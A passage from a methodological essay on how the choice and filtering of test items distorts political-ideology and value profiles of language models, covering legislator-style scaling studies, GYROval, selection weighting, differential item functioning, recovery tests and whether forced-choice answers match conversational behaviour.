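with a margin of error of about five percentage points. A hundred extra questions are enough to correct an error of 36 points. The model and its settings have to be the same as in the original test, which is not guaranteed even when the name is unchanged, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's new refusals showed.

Testers can also copy the Swiss rule that at least one vote on every bill must be recorded. For a test built from pairs of values, that would mean keeping at least one scenario per pair, drawn at random before any scenarios are filtered by the models' answers. One scenario gives little information about its own pair, but together these scenarios form a sample that was not filtered for disagreement.

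Neither remedy accounts for situations that nobody wrote down. Members of Congress had to deal with labour relations in 1935 whether or not the issue would later help a researcher place them on a scale. Party leaders, not researchers, influence which bills come to a vote. An AI tester, however, chooses the values, has the dilemmas written and then decides which to keep. Even asking the model about every discarded dilemma would therefore show only how it answers the tester's whole pool, not how often it chooses honesty with real users.

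## Language models placed on scales built for legislators, judges and voters

Researchers have also put language models on the scales that political scientists built for people. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on bills, decide court cases and answer a voter survey, and compared them with people who had done the same. The current version includes 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because mostly the same models were given three very different sets of items, the study shows how much a model's position can change from one test to another, but it provides much less evidence about why the position changes.

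### Three tests for largely the same models

| | Congress | Supreme Court | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,221 floor votes since 2007 | 1,749 cases, 2006–2026 | 46 survey questions |
| Role given to the model | Member of the House | Supreme Court justice | Voter taking a survey |
| Comparison group | 1,327 members of Congress | 16 justices | About 60,000 respondents |
| Scaling method | W-NOMINATE | One-dimensional Bayesian model | Principal component analysis |

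For the floor votes, which are votes of a whole chamber, Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, described a bill or resolution, and asked for "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain". The prompt named no party or district, so a model could vote like a Democrat on one bill and like a Republican on the next. The researchers left out committee and procedural votes, which is sensible because a language model would struggle to make sense of a motion to adjourn. They then used W-NOMINATE, a version of the NOMINATE method, to place models and legislators on the same map. The votes span ten Congresses, so few members could have voted on all of them, but every model was asked about each one.

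In the court exercise, the models ruled on cases as justices and could answer "Neither". The figure that compares them with the justices leaves out any model that chose "Neither" in more than half of the cases. Votes by individual justices exist for 1,444 of the 1,749 cases. The other 305, which include unsigned orders and decisions about whether to hear a case, cannot help place a model relative to the justices.

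The survey questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey of US voters, and covered eight topics, including abortion, gun control and health care. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most among respondents. If people who support a ban on assault rifles also tend to support abortion rights, both answers get large weights in the same direction. Because there are 60,000 voters and only about 40 models, the voters' answers determine what the scale measures. The results by topic exclude four models that refused too often, gave unstable answers or changed their answers with the order of the options.

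The court and survey exclusions both depend on the models' answers, as in the studies that dropped uncooperative models.

### Moderate in Congress, liberal among voters

On the first dimension of the congressional map, most models look moderate compared with the legislators, but on the voter scale every model falls on the Democratic side. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a position can be well to the left of the average voter and still to the right of most Democrats in Congress. The two scales have no common unit or origin. Only the models answered both sets of items, and they played a different role each time.

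The number of dimensions also affects how moderate the models look. In an earlier version of the paper, with 31 models, a second dimension labelled civil rights and social justice put the models well to the left of most Democratic members.

The difference in how the two tests rank the models is harder to explain. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on the floor votes and among the most liberal on the survey. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE ranks as more conservative on the survey than on the floor votes. Shifting or stretching a scale cannot make two models swap places, so something else must differ between the tests.

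The survey positions are also scored by topic. On each topic, 0 is the average for strong Democrats and 1 is the average for strong Republicans.

| Topic | GLM 5 Turbo | Phi 3.5 MoE | Median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | −0.90 | −0.21 | 0.39 |
| Gun control | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Immigration | 1.92 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Abortion | 1.26 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Climate | −0.41 | −0.65 | 0.14 |
| Police | −0.61 | 1.45 | 0.43 |
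| Government spending | −1.23 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.17 |

Phi is still near the conservative end when its scores on the eight topics are given equal weight. Its plain average of 0.28 is the fourth highest of the 39 models in the source table. GLM is near the liberal end on the overall scale, but whether it counts as one of the most liberal models depends on how the questions are weighted. It has the most liberal score of the 39 on health care, government spending and executive orders, but the most conservative on immigration and the second most conservative on abortion. Its plain average is −0.03, only about a third of the way up from the liberal end.

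When the researchers reworded the prompt, they could compare GLM's support-or-oppose answers on only about 19% of the questions. Some of the model's extreme scores could come from the way the analysis treats missing answers.

### Moderation or scatter

A model can land in the middle of a scale because it takes middling positions or because its votes have little to do with what the scale measures. Aldahoul and colleagues provide a figure that helps to tell these apart. For each bill or case, they recorded +1 if the model sided with the usual Republican vote and −1 if it sided with the usual Democratic vote, and then took the variance. (For the court, the parties stand for the two blocs of justices.) If a share p of the answers is +1, the mean is 2p − 1 and the variance is

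1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

The median variance was 0.99 for the court cases, which corresponds to a split of 55 to 45, and 0.66 for the bills, or about 79 to 21. Only the cases were split essentially evenly, although the paper describes both that way.

The researchers suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely shows which answer is the conservative one. This seems plausible, and it undermines the idea that the models are judicial moderates. A respondent that decided every case by tossing a coin would also side with each bloc about half the time. It would be useful to see where the same scaling places such a respondent.

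The majority party largely controls which bills reach the House floor, so a "Yay" on a party-line bill is usually a vote with the majority. Democrats controlled the House in four of the ten Congresses and Republicans in six. A model that answered "Yay" to everything would usually agree with whichever party held the House on party-line bills, and would look fairly moderate across all ten Congresses. The same model would look like a loyal Republican if it were tested only on bills from the 118th Congress, when Republicans were in control.

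This is another case of unbalanced keying, because the number of reverse-keyed items depends on which party controlled the House. Comparing each model's votes on bills from Democratic and Republican Houses would show whether a habit of voting "Yay" affects the model's position.

### Separating the possible causes

Between the congressional and voter exercises, the researchers changed the items, the role, the answer options, the comparison group and the scaling method. Any of these changes could have contributed to the reversal of GLM and Phi. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of item selection, even though the items are the most visible difference.

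The problem is easiest to see with just two of the five factors.

| Role | Floor votes | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| House member | GLM more conservative than Phi | Not tested |
| Voter | Not tested | GLM more liberal than Phi |

A crossed design would also ask each model the survey questions as a House member and the bills as a voter. If GLM were more conservative than Phi on the bills in both roles, and more liberal on the survey questions in both, the items would explain why the models' order changes. If GLM were more conservative on both sets of items whenever the models played House members, the role would explain it. Other patterns would mean that the effect of the items depends on the role.

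Both sets of items should also appear with and without a neutral option, because a model that abstains on difficult bills cannot do so on a survey that accepts only support or oppose. This gives eight combinations of item set, role and answer options. With all 46 survey questions and a random 200 of the bills, each model would answer 246 items four times, once for each pairing of role and answer options. The total of 984 questions is fewer than the 1,221 bills each model has already voted on.

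The researchers could test whether the scaling method changes the order of the models without collecting new answers, by running principal component analysis on the floor votes or fitting a Bayesian ideal-point model to the survey. They already did a similar check for the 118th Congress by calculating how often each model voted with members of each party. Most models were again fairly close to the middle compared with the legislators, so W-NOMINATE alone probably doesn't explain why they look moderate on that Congress's votes.

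The comparison group is the hardest factor to separate because doing so requires people who have answered more than one kind of item. A survey could ask voters how they would have voted on some of the 1,221 bills. The models' positions on those bills could then be estimated twice, once among legislators and once among voters. Court cases can serve the same purpose. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' political leanings on Supreme Court cases with those of survey respondents and of the models' training data.

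Even if the items clearly affected the results, it would still be unclear which of their features mattered. Bills cover many subjects that the survey doesn't, and they are often technical. Repeating the comparison with only bills on the survey's eight topics would show how much of the difference comes from subject matter.

### One topic, two sets of questions

Much less changes in one of the study's comparisons. The models answered questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the voter survey in the same role, and the researchers used the same scaling method for both. Each edition has six questions on abortion.

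On the 2022 questions, 14 of the 38 models with scores in both years were closer to the average strong Republican than to the average strong Democrat. On the 2024 questions, only Google's Gemma 3 was closer to the Republican average, and Falcon 3 was at the midpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.70 to −0.21, and GLM 5 Turbo's fell from 1.26 to 0.08. The median voter's score fell only from 0.26 to 0.17.

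The same models answered both questionnaires, so the difference doesn't reflect a shift in their views between 2022 and 2024. The scale changed somewhat, because each year's strong partisans define its 0 and 1, but the choice of questions is the most likely reason for most of the difference. This comparison is the study's best evidence that item selection matters.

With so few questions, a single answer can also change a model's score a lot. On the 2024 abortion questions, 32 of the 38 models have one of two scores, −0.21 or 0.17, and the gap between them may be due to a different answer to one question.

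### The case for the estimates

Aldahoul and colleagues offer several reasons to take their estimates seriously. They first varied the prompts for the 2022 survey and measured how well the new answers agreed with the original ones. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model gives the liberal answer to 80% of the questions under both prompts, its answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.7 then means that the answers match on about 90% of the questions. On a survey of 46 questions, four or five answers would differ between the two prompts.

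The average kappa was 0.77 when the researchers reworded the voter prompt, 0.72 when they removed the role and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model. These averages cover 33 models and leave out any that gave too few usable answers under one of the prompts. GLM 5 Turbo and Phi 3.5 MoE, the two models that change places, were both excluded, so the headline figures of about 0.7 don't cover them. The averages fall to 0.67, 0.62 and 0.53 in tables that include nearly all the models and count refusals as a third kind of answer.

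Phi's survey answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the voter prompt (0.65) or removed the role (0.69). They were not stable when Phi answered as a language model (0.13), largely because it then gave few usable answers. GLM's answers were less stable than Phi's with the reworded prompts (0.34) and without a role (0).

The researchers also repeated identical prompts to 31 mostly older models and found almost perfect agreement. This suggests little random variation, although they had set the models to give their most probable answer each time. Changing the order of the options affected the answers more. On bills from the 118th Congress, Phi's agreement was 0.98 for repeated prompts and 0.66 when the order changed, so its place among the more liberal models on floor votes may partly reflect a response bias. The test did not include GLM.

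These checks all repeat or reword the same questions, so none of them tests the effect of item selection. The tests of the role also used only survey questions, so they don't show how the models' floor votes would change without the legislator role.

Aldahoul and colleagues also argue that a language model has no single underlying ideology to estimate, but many patterns of response that depend on the role and instructions it is given. They interpret their scores as describing how a model responds as a legislator, a justice and a voter. Under this interpretation, a model can take different positions in Congress and in the survey without contradicting itself. But the scores for each role still depend on the items used. GLM 5 Turbo's position as a House member, for example, is estimated from 1,221 particular votes.

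The finding that a model can be moderate overall but partisan on single issues bears directly on item selection. In the 2022 survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 3 and Grok 4 all score 1.05 on gun control, slightly more conservative than the average strong Republican, and −0.21 on health care, slightly more liberal than the average strong Democrat. GPT-4o is one of the few consistent models, scoring 0 or below on all eight topics.

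Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than these topic scores. The researchers measure each respondent's inconsistency as the variance of the answers, with conservative answers coded as +1 and liberal ones as −1. The models average 0.60, close to strong partisans at 0.61 and below the median voter at about 0.79. But this variance depends only on the share of conservative answers, as the formula above shows. Anyone who gives equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers gets a variance of 1, including a true centrist who finds half of the proposals too liberal and half too conservative.

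A second measure of inconsistency depends more directly on the choice of items. It is the inverse of the standard error of each respondent's position in an item response model, and it is about 4.5 for strong partisans and 5.6 for the median voter. According to the paper, this survey's questions are densest in the middle, which makes estimates most precise there, so a high value may mean only that the survey has many questions suited to the respondent's position. Adding questions that distinguish among strong partisans would raise the measure for them even if their views stayed the same.

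The topic scores avoid this problem because they compare models and voters on the same questions. They also show how the mix of topics can determine a model's overall position. Phi 3.5 MoE scores 1.45 on policing and −0.65 on climate. If a test took a plain average of three policing questions for every climate question, Phi would score 0.93, close to the average strong Republican. With that ratio reversed, it would score −0.13, slightly more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The actual survey had eight questions on policing and five on climate, a mix its designers chose for studying voters.

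## Checks that use the test items themselves

The mix of topics alone could move Phi 3.5 MoE's measured position from near the average strong Republican to slightly left of the average strong Democrat. Testers can check for such effects before they publish a profile, using only their candidate items, their filters and the models' answers.

### A record of every candidate item

The tester first needs a list of every scenario written or generated for the test, with its source, its topic and, if it didn't reach the final test, the stage at which it was dropped and why. The tester can then compute the share of scenarios kept at each stage for each topic and source. A stage that keeps 60% of the scenarios about friends and 5% of those about employers has changed the mix of topics. A filter that uses the tested models' answers is a warning sign even if it keeps the same share of every topic.

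In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) published most of such a record. They started from 510 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used to estimate models' utilities. They dropped eight of the 30 categories, including jobs, films and legal rights for AIs, because the outcomes in them had no clear order from worse to better. Further exclusions left 181 outcomes in 12 categories. A language model wrote a series of weaker and stronger versions of each outcome. Human reviewers and then GPT-5.5 checked the series, and 100 remained. The results therefore cover about a fifth of the original outcomes and none of those about jobs.

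The researchers kept a series only if GPT-5.5 ranked all its versions in the intended order. The tested models, which included three sizes of GPT-5.4, later agreed with that order in 97.3% of direct comparisons. This filter probably accounts for some of the agreement.

GYROval, the test of cultural values by Didenko and colleagues, is less fully documented. Three experts approved 91 scenarios, which served as examples for generating the rest, but the released materials don't include the experts' criteria or how often they agreed. Readers therefore can't tell which kinds of scenario the experts tended to reject.

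Auditing the final item file takes very little work. Didenko and colleagues found in their own file one duplicated scenario and four spellings of the names of the two value scales, so a program that grouped items by name would have reported four scales. They also found that the option that counts toward the score came second in 129 (91.5%) of the 141 scenarios where an automatic rule could identify it. The main run always showed the options in the same order.

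### Answers to the dropped items

A record shows which items a filter removed but not whether the models would have answered them differently. To find out, the tester can put a random sample of the dropped items to the same models, as in the earlier example where 100 extra questions corrected an error of 36 points. If k is the share of candidates kept, the true share in the pool is

E[Y] = k·E[Y|S=1] + (1 − k)·E[Y|S=0].

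Subtracting this from E[Y|S=1] gives

E[Y|S=1] − E[Y] = (1 − k)(E[Y|S=1] − E[Y|S=0]).

The selection effect is therefore the share of items dropped times the difference in the model's choice rate between kept and dropped items. In the honesty example, the test dropped 82% of the situations, and the model chose honesty in 44.4% of the kept ones and 87.8% of the dropped ones. The effect is 0.82 × (44.4 − 87.8), or about −36 points.

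A stage that drops 2% of the items can move a percentage by at most two points, so it hardly needs checking. But if a stage drops 90% of the items, and the results for the dropped and kept items differ by ten points, the error is nine points. It is better to sample the dropped items separately for each reason they were dropped, because dropping near-duplicates and dropping mild dilemmas could have opposite effects that cancel in a pooled sample. Items dropped as incoherent don't need to be sampled, because they describe no real situation and the answers to them shouldn't count.

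This check misses anything lost before the list began, such as the scenarios that Zhang and colleagues' generating models refused to write.

### Weighting items by their chance of selection

If the tester knows how likely each situation was to enter the test, the kept items alone can be enough. Let πᵢ be the probability that situation i enters, and give each kept item the weight wᵢ = 1/πᵢ. The weighted share is

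Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A situation with a 10% chance of selection enters the test one time in ten and counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once. In the honesty example, the chances were 0.1 for situations where the model would choose honesty and 0.5 for the others. The weights are therefore 10 and 2, and the 80 honest and 100 kind choices give

(80 × 10) / (80 × 10 + 100 × 2) = 800 / 1,000 = 80%.

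Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It requires that the probabilities are known and that none of them is zero.

Only a tester who selected items by chance at fixed rates knows the selection probabilities exactly. Other testers can estimate them from the record by sorting the candidates into groups and computing the share kept in each. If a tester kept 20 of the 200 candidates in a group, each kept item gets a weight of 10. This works only if, within each group, whether an item was kept is unrelated to how the model would answer it. In the honesty example, if the tester grouped the situations by topic and the filter had kept 18% of every topic, all the weights would be equal and the estimate would still be 44%.

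Weighting cannot correct for situations that had no chance of selection. Suppose the writers excluded 300 of the 800 honest situations because they found them too easy. The test would keep about 50 of the other 500, and the weighted estimate would be 500/700 = 71%. The tester could detect the problem by adding up the weights, which should total roughly the number of candidates. Here they would total about 700, well short of 1,000. The tester would need a record of the candidates to make this comparison.

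A single item with a very small selection probability can also change the estimate a lot. One extra item with a selection probability of 0.001 would weigh as much as the other 180 together. If the model chose kindness on it, the estimate would fall from 80% to 40%, and if it chose honesty, the estimate would rise to 90%. A tester should therefore report the largest weights along with the weighted and unweighted results.

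### Separate estimates by source, topic and role

The tester can also compute the profile separately for each item source, generating model, topic and filter stage. If a respondent appears to favor honesty on dilemmas written by one model and kindness on those written by another, the pooled profile depends on how many dilemmas each model wrote.

Didenko and colleagues built GYROval for comparisons of this kind. It has 224 scenarios, one for each combination of seven topics, four roles and eight facets of value. For three of the 20 models, the table shows how often the model chose the second option, which nearly always represents the value being counted.

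| Model | Advising a person | Acting as an agent | Choosing for a person | Judging someone's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 79% | 85% | 88% |
| T-Lite | 57% | 70% | 56% | 86% |
| Sonar Pro | 63% | 35% | 55% | 68% |

Across all the models, the counted share was 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted as agents. By topic, it ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. The models' ranking was more stable at the ends than in the middle. On the scale from obedience to emancipation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, while T-Lite came 19th in one role and fourth in another.

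Some disagreement between subsets is bound to occur by chance, because each role has only 28 scenarios per scale. To measure how much, the researchers repeatedly shuffled scenarios between the roles and recomputed the rankings. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.80 with shuffled roles and 0.65 with the real roles on the emancipation scale, and 0.56 and 0.35 on the sacred–secular scale, so the roles change the rankings. For topics on the sacred–secular scale, the real and shuffled figures were too close to show any effect.

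If all the sources share a slant, this check finds nothing. Three generating models that all avoid easy dilemmas will produce three similar profiles.

Combining the sources into one estimate can hide the effects of selection. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) points out that researchers tend to use different measures of political candidates' positions interchangeably, and proposes extracting what the measures have in common. This helps when a study needs a single position for each candidate, but it leaves out the disagreement between sources, which is needed to check for selection.

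### Uncertainty over clusters of scenarios

Scenarios from the same seed usually resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose a test has 50 seeds with ten scenarios each, and a model chooses honesty in 60% of the 500. Treating the scenarios as independent gives a margin of error of 4.3 points. If answers within a seed correlate at 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the margin is 8.3 points.

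A cluster bootstrap estimates this margin without a formula. The analyst draws 50 seeds at random with replacement, includes all ten of a seed's scenarios each time it is drawn, and recomputes the profile. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If two models' ranks often swap across the repetitions, the data don't support ranking one above the other. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 clusters, because intervals from fewer tend to be too narrow.

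The choice of unit of analysis can determine whether a study finds significant differences. Didenko and colleagues gave most models each scenario 30 times, but the repeated answers were nearly identical, so the thousands of answers from a typical model contained about as much information as 227 independent ones. When the researchers compared 11 models' English and Russian answers on both scales, 11 of the 22 differences were significant after correction when they counted every answer separately, but none were when they treated each scenario as one observation.

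Bootstrapping also needs care with measures of agreement between rankings, because resampling adds noise that lowers the agreement. For two of the 12 agreement figures in GYROval, the bootstrap interval lay entirely below the figure itself.

Even a correct interval only describes further scenarios from the same process.

### Changing the mix of items

A tester can also draw several tests with deliberately different mixes of items, instead of redrawing items in their current proportions. Most of the evidence on how much the mix matters comes from tests of capability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) combined 54 existing benchmarks into a collection called BenchHub and labelled every question by subject. In each of 100 simulations, it built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: a simple random sample, a sample balanced by subject, and two samples that copied the subject mixes of MixEval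 and Chatbot Arena, two well-known general evaluations. About a quarter of Chatbot Arena's questions concern the humanities and social sciences, compared with more than half of MixEval's.

Across the 15 models tested, accuracy varied between the four mixes by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest ranges for a single model were 4.95 points in English and 7.25 in Korean. More than half of the comparisons between two mixes showed a statistically significant change in a model's typical rank, but the score ranges are more useful because even small changes can be significant with 100 simulations.

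These results don't predict how much a value profile would change. A question about physics has the same right answer in any test, while a model may reasonably favour honesty in one kind of situation and kindness in another. GYROval's gaps of more than 20 points between roles and between topics suggest that the mix of roles and topics could matter more for values, although those gaps are between single roles or topics, not whole mixes.

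Selecting capability questions by how models answer them can move scores much further. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept about 35% of the questions in 15 benchmarks. They selected them using measures of quality, one of which penalises questions that a smaller model answers correctly and a larger one from the same family gets wrong. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93), but the average score of the strongest model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, and that of the smallest DeepSeek model fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. Removing questions that small models answer better than large ones will widen the gap between their scores.

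Three of the 14 models were not used to choose the questions. The largest of these moved from ninth place to seventh, and its score rose by only 7.2 points. A tester who must filter questions by the models' answers should leave some models out of that step and compare their results before and after filtering in the same way.

### Items that work differently for different models

An item has differential item functioning if groups of respondents with the same overall position on the scale answer it differently. Suppose Claude and GPT models at the same position choose honesty equally often on most dilemmas, but on one dilemma the Claude models choose it 70% of the time and the GPT models 50%. The gap comes from something in that dilemma other than the models' general honesty.

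To measure this, an analyst adds a term for each family to an item response model:

P(family f chooses the first option on item i) = logistic(ηᵢ + bᵢ + δᵢf).

Here ηᵢ is what the respondent's general position predicts for the item, bᵢ is how readily respondents choose the item's first option, and δᵢf is family f's extra tendency to choose it. The δ values for an item add up to zero, and the distance between the largest and the smallest measures how differently the families respond to the item. In the example, this distance is the difference in log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.85.

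Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used this approach on five capability benchmarks and thousands of open models from five families. They split the models into two halves by uploader. They grouped the questions by topic and difficulty and, using one half of the models, kept the 50% of each group on which the families differed least. They then scored the other half of the models on those questions, weighting the questions so that each group kept its original share of the test. For comparison, they built 1,000 tests of the same length from randomly chosen questions, with the same weights.

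The overall rankings barely changed, but the results of many close comparisons between models from different families did. The table shows these changes for pairs of models that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order with the selected questions | With random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
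| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Both kinds of test used the same group weights, so the first four rows also show that restoring each group's share by weighting does not undo selection within the groups.

Families explain only part of this, because close pairs from the same family also changed order more often with the selected questions than with random ones, by about ten percentage points in those four benchmarks. No family gained consistently. When two language models labelled the content of 250 matched pairs of questions, neither topic nor style explained which questions separated the families. Zheng and Yang's result supports requiring evidence that a lead of less than a point holds when the questions change, but they don't claim that the selected questions make a better test.

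This study would be hard to repeat with value tests. With 12 models from four companies, each family has about three members, too few to estimate its tendency on a single item. The method also cannot detect a bias that shifts a family's results on every item, however many models are tested, because it treats such a shift as part of the family's position. For example, if the writers word every honest option harshly and one family avoids harsh wording, that family will look less honest on every item, and no item will stand out.

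An unusual item may still be a good one. One company's models may really be less open about employers' secrets than their honesty on other topics would predict. Deleting the items about secrets would then hide a difference that the profile should show.

A better response is to let positions vary by topic. In *Multiple Ideal Points*, Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland (2021) developed a model in which a legislator can have one ideal point on agriculture and another on defence, both on a common scale. The model can test whether the two are exactly equal, and it pools information across topics to make the estimates less uncertain. They illustrate it with votes in the US House of Representatives. In a value test, clear differences between a language model's positions on friends and on employers would mean that one overall score describes neither well.

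Fitting each topic separately and standardising the results is simpler, but *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) points out that standardised positions don't necessarily share a scale. No such statistical model can detect a shift that all respondents share. If every language model is less honest about employers' secrets by the same amount, the answers look the same as they would if those dilemmas were harder. Only differences between the models' shifts are detectable, so the analyst has to assume that some of the models, or their average, did not shift.

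### Changing an option step by step

Another check is to vary one feature of an item by degrees and see whether the model's choices change accordingly. In the dilemma about the dull first chapter, the friend might plan to keep the novel in a drawer, send it to an agent, or spend their savings on printing it. The case for honesty gets stronger with each plan. If a model tells the truth when the novel will stay in a drawer but praises it when the friend is about to spend their savings, its choices probably depend on something other than the stakes.

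Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model configurations this way, though with outcomes instead of dilemmas. Each of their 100 series, which they call ladders, has seven steps from least to most desirable. The models compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with the options in both orders. For a given ladder and alternative, this yields seven win rates, and a consistent respondent should have

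p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

On average, only 59.5% of these curves never fell. The share ranged from 10.1% for a base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The steps still predicted choices well on held-out comparisons, so the models do respond to the steps. But they often respond unevenly, which a method that fits one utility to each outcome can miss.

The result also depends on which items are on the test. For models with reasoning on, consistency averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for outcomes about personal freedom. The same models would have looked highly consistent on a test drawn mostly from the first category.

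A weakness of strict monotonicity as a measure is that a flat curve passes, even if the model rejects all seven steps every time and its win rate is zero throughout. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most curves that never fell, but it also had the smallest share with a statistically clear trend (58%), and its average curve was nearly flat. It may have been consistent partly because the steps seldom changed its answer. A position lock at one step could also make a curve fail when the model's preferences are in order, because it would pull the win rate at that step to 50%. Reporting flat curves and locked steps separately would help to distinguish these cases.

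### Changing the analysis

Testers can also rerun the analysis with other reasonable choices. Didenko and colleagues tried 48 versions of the analysis, varying whether they kept the duplicate scenario, how they averaged the answers and whether they dropped scenarios with few usable replies. Six measures of agreement between rankings moved by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing unusable answers with the most common answer to the same scenario changed these measures by at most about 0.005.

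This check rules out that one convenient choice in the analysis produced the result. It is weak evidence about the items, because all 48 specifications use practically the same scenarios, with the same prompt and the same order of options. Unusable answers made up less than 2% of the English data, so their treatment could hardly have mattered. A more demanding set of specifications would leave out one topic, one generating model or one filter at a time.

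The fixed order of the options is a particular concern. A model that tends to choose the second option will do so in every role, on every topic and in all 48 specifications, and this tendency will help keep its rank stable. An early pilot found no substantial order effects, but no one recorded its size or the models it used. Comparing answers in both option orders, as in the check for position locks, tests for such effects directly.

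### Recovery tests

In a recovery test, the tester simulates respondents with known values and checks whether the whole procedure recovers those values. The tester gives each simulated respondent a position and a rule for answering, such as the logistic formula with a cut point that depends on how much the truth would hurt. The respondents answer every item in the full candidate pool. The tester then applies the real filters, which remove some of the items, and computes profiles with the real scoring method.

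A tester can use simulated models to check the scoring before any real model answers a question. Suppose two simulated models each choose honesty in 80% of situations, independently of each other, and the filter keeps only the items on which they disagree. Each model makes the honest choice on half of those items, so both score 50%. The scores correctly show no difference between the models, but they don't recover the 80% rate.

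One run can come close to the true value by chance, so the tester repeats the simulation several hundred times. The tester then reports the average error, which measures bias, and the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value, which shows whether the stated uncertainty is right. If only 60% of the intervals contain it, they are too narrow, perhaps because the method ignores clusters.

Another check is to work out how respondents without any values would score, such as one that tosses a coin, one that always chooses the second option, and one that always takes the more cautious action. In GYROval, a respondent that always chose the second option would score about 91% on the counted values, assuming that the 84 scenarios the automatic rule couldn't classify follow the pattern of the others. The highest score of any real model was 84%, so this respondent would rank as the most emancipative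 and secular of all without reading the scenarios.

A failed recovery test is hard to dismiss because the tester knows the right answer, but a pass is weaker evidence because the simulated respondents follow rules that the tester wrote. If each respondent has a single position and the scoring model assumes this, the model will almost certainly pass. The simulation should therefore include respondents that break the model's assumptions, such as near-copies of one another, models that are frank with friends but discreet about employers, and models that refuse when the kind answer would be a lie. Simulating refusals can also show whether the bounds described earlier contain the true share.

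### Situations outside the candidate pool

All these checks use the answers to items in the candidate pool, so they cannot show how a model behaves in situations that are not in it. Suppose the pool covers a fifth of the target population, and a model chooses honesty in 80% of the situations in the pool. If h is its share of honest choices in the rest, its overall share is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × h.

This is 16% if h is zero and 96% if h is 100%. The answers to the pool's items are the same either way, so every check gives the same result. In both cases, reweighting restores the 80%, the sample of dropped items matches it, and the recovery test succeeds.

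In practice the tester doesn't know that the pool covers a fifth of the population, because a list of candidates doesn't show how many situations nobody thought of. Finding those situations requires a source that the writers did not control, such as a random sample of people's existing conversations with the model.

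## Whether forced choices match behaviour outside the test

People who read a value profile usually want to know how a model treats its users, and users rarely ask it to pick A or B. For example, a user might paste the dull first chapter of a novel into a chat and ask for comments. The model can call it dull, praise it, put one criticism among three compliments, or ask who the book is for. Even a forced-choice test based on a random sample of such situations could fail to predict which of these replies the model would give.

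A test has convergent validity if its results agree with another measure of the same value. For instance, a model that usually chooses the honest option should also rate honest options higher when it sees them one at a time. A test has predictive validity if its results predict behaviour outside the test, such as how often the model tells users about problems in their work. Convergent validity alone does not show that a test predicts behaviour, because two tests can share a flaw. If both make it obvious that honesty is the topic, a model may look honest on both and still flatter its users.

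Suppose a model chooses honesty on 80% of items but writes an honest reply in only 50% of conversations. The test may overstate the model's preference for honesty, for example because the honest option usually comes second and the model tends to pick the second option. The comparison may be flawed, because the conversations cover different situations or because whoever labels the replies overlooks polite criticism. Or both figures may be correct, and the model gives honesty less weight when writing replies than when choosing between options.

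In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models, which companies have since replaced, the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The test offers four grades of agreement and no neutral answer. Without an extra instruction to choose, no model picked an option more than 76% of the time. The researchers then asked two of the models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral 7B did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-sided pattern looks more like a response bias in one of the formats than a change of political views. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting of the test.

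### The same dilemmas as questions and as conversations

ConflictScope, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, allows a closer comparison. It generates scenarios for each pair of values on a user's list and keeps those that could realistically arise between a user and an assistant and in which the two values genuinely conflict. In one scenario, a nursing home resident has advanced pancreatic cancer but believes that medication will help. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to explain the diagnosis to her. The harmless option is to suggest ways to keep the mother comfortable without discussing that she is dying, and the honest option is to advise full disclosure.

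The researchers give the tested models each scenario in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the models pick one of two actions. In the simulated conversation, a language model writes the user's message and the tested model replies freely. The researchers then determine which value each reply favours and combine the results into a ranking. Models favoured personal values, such as the user's autonomy, more in the conversations than in the multiple-choice format, and protective values, such as harmlessness, less.

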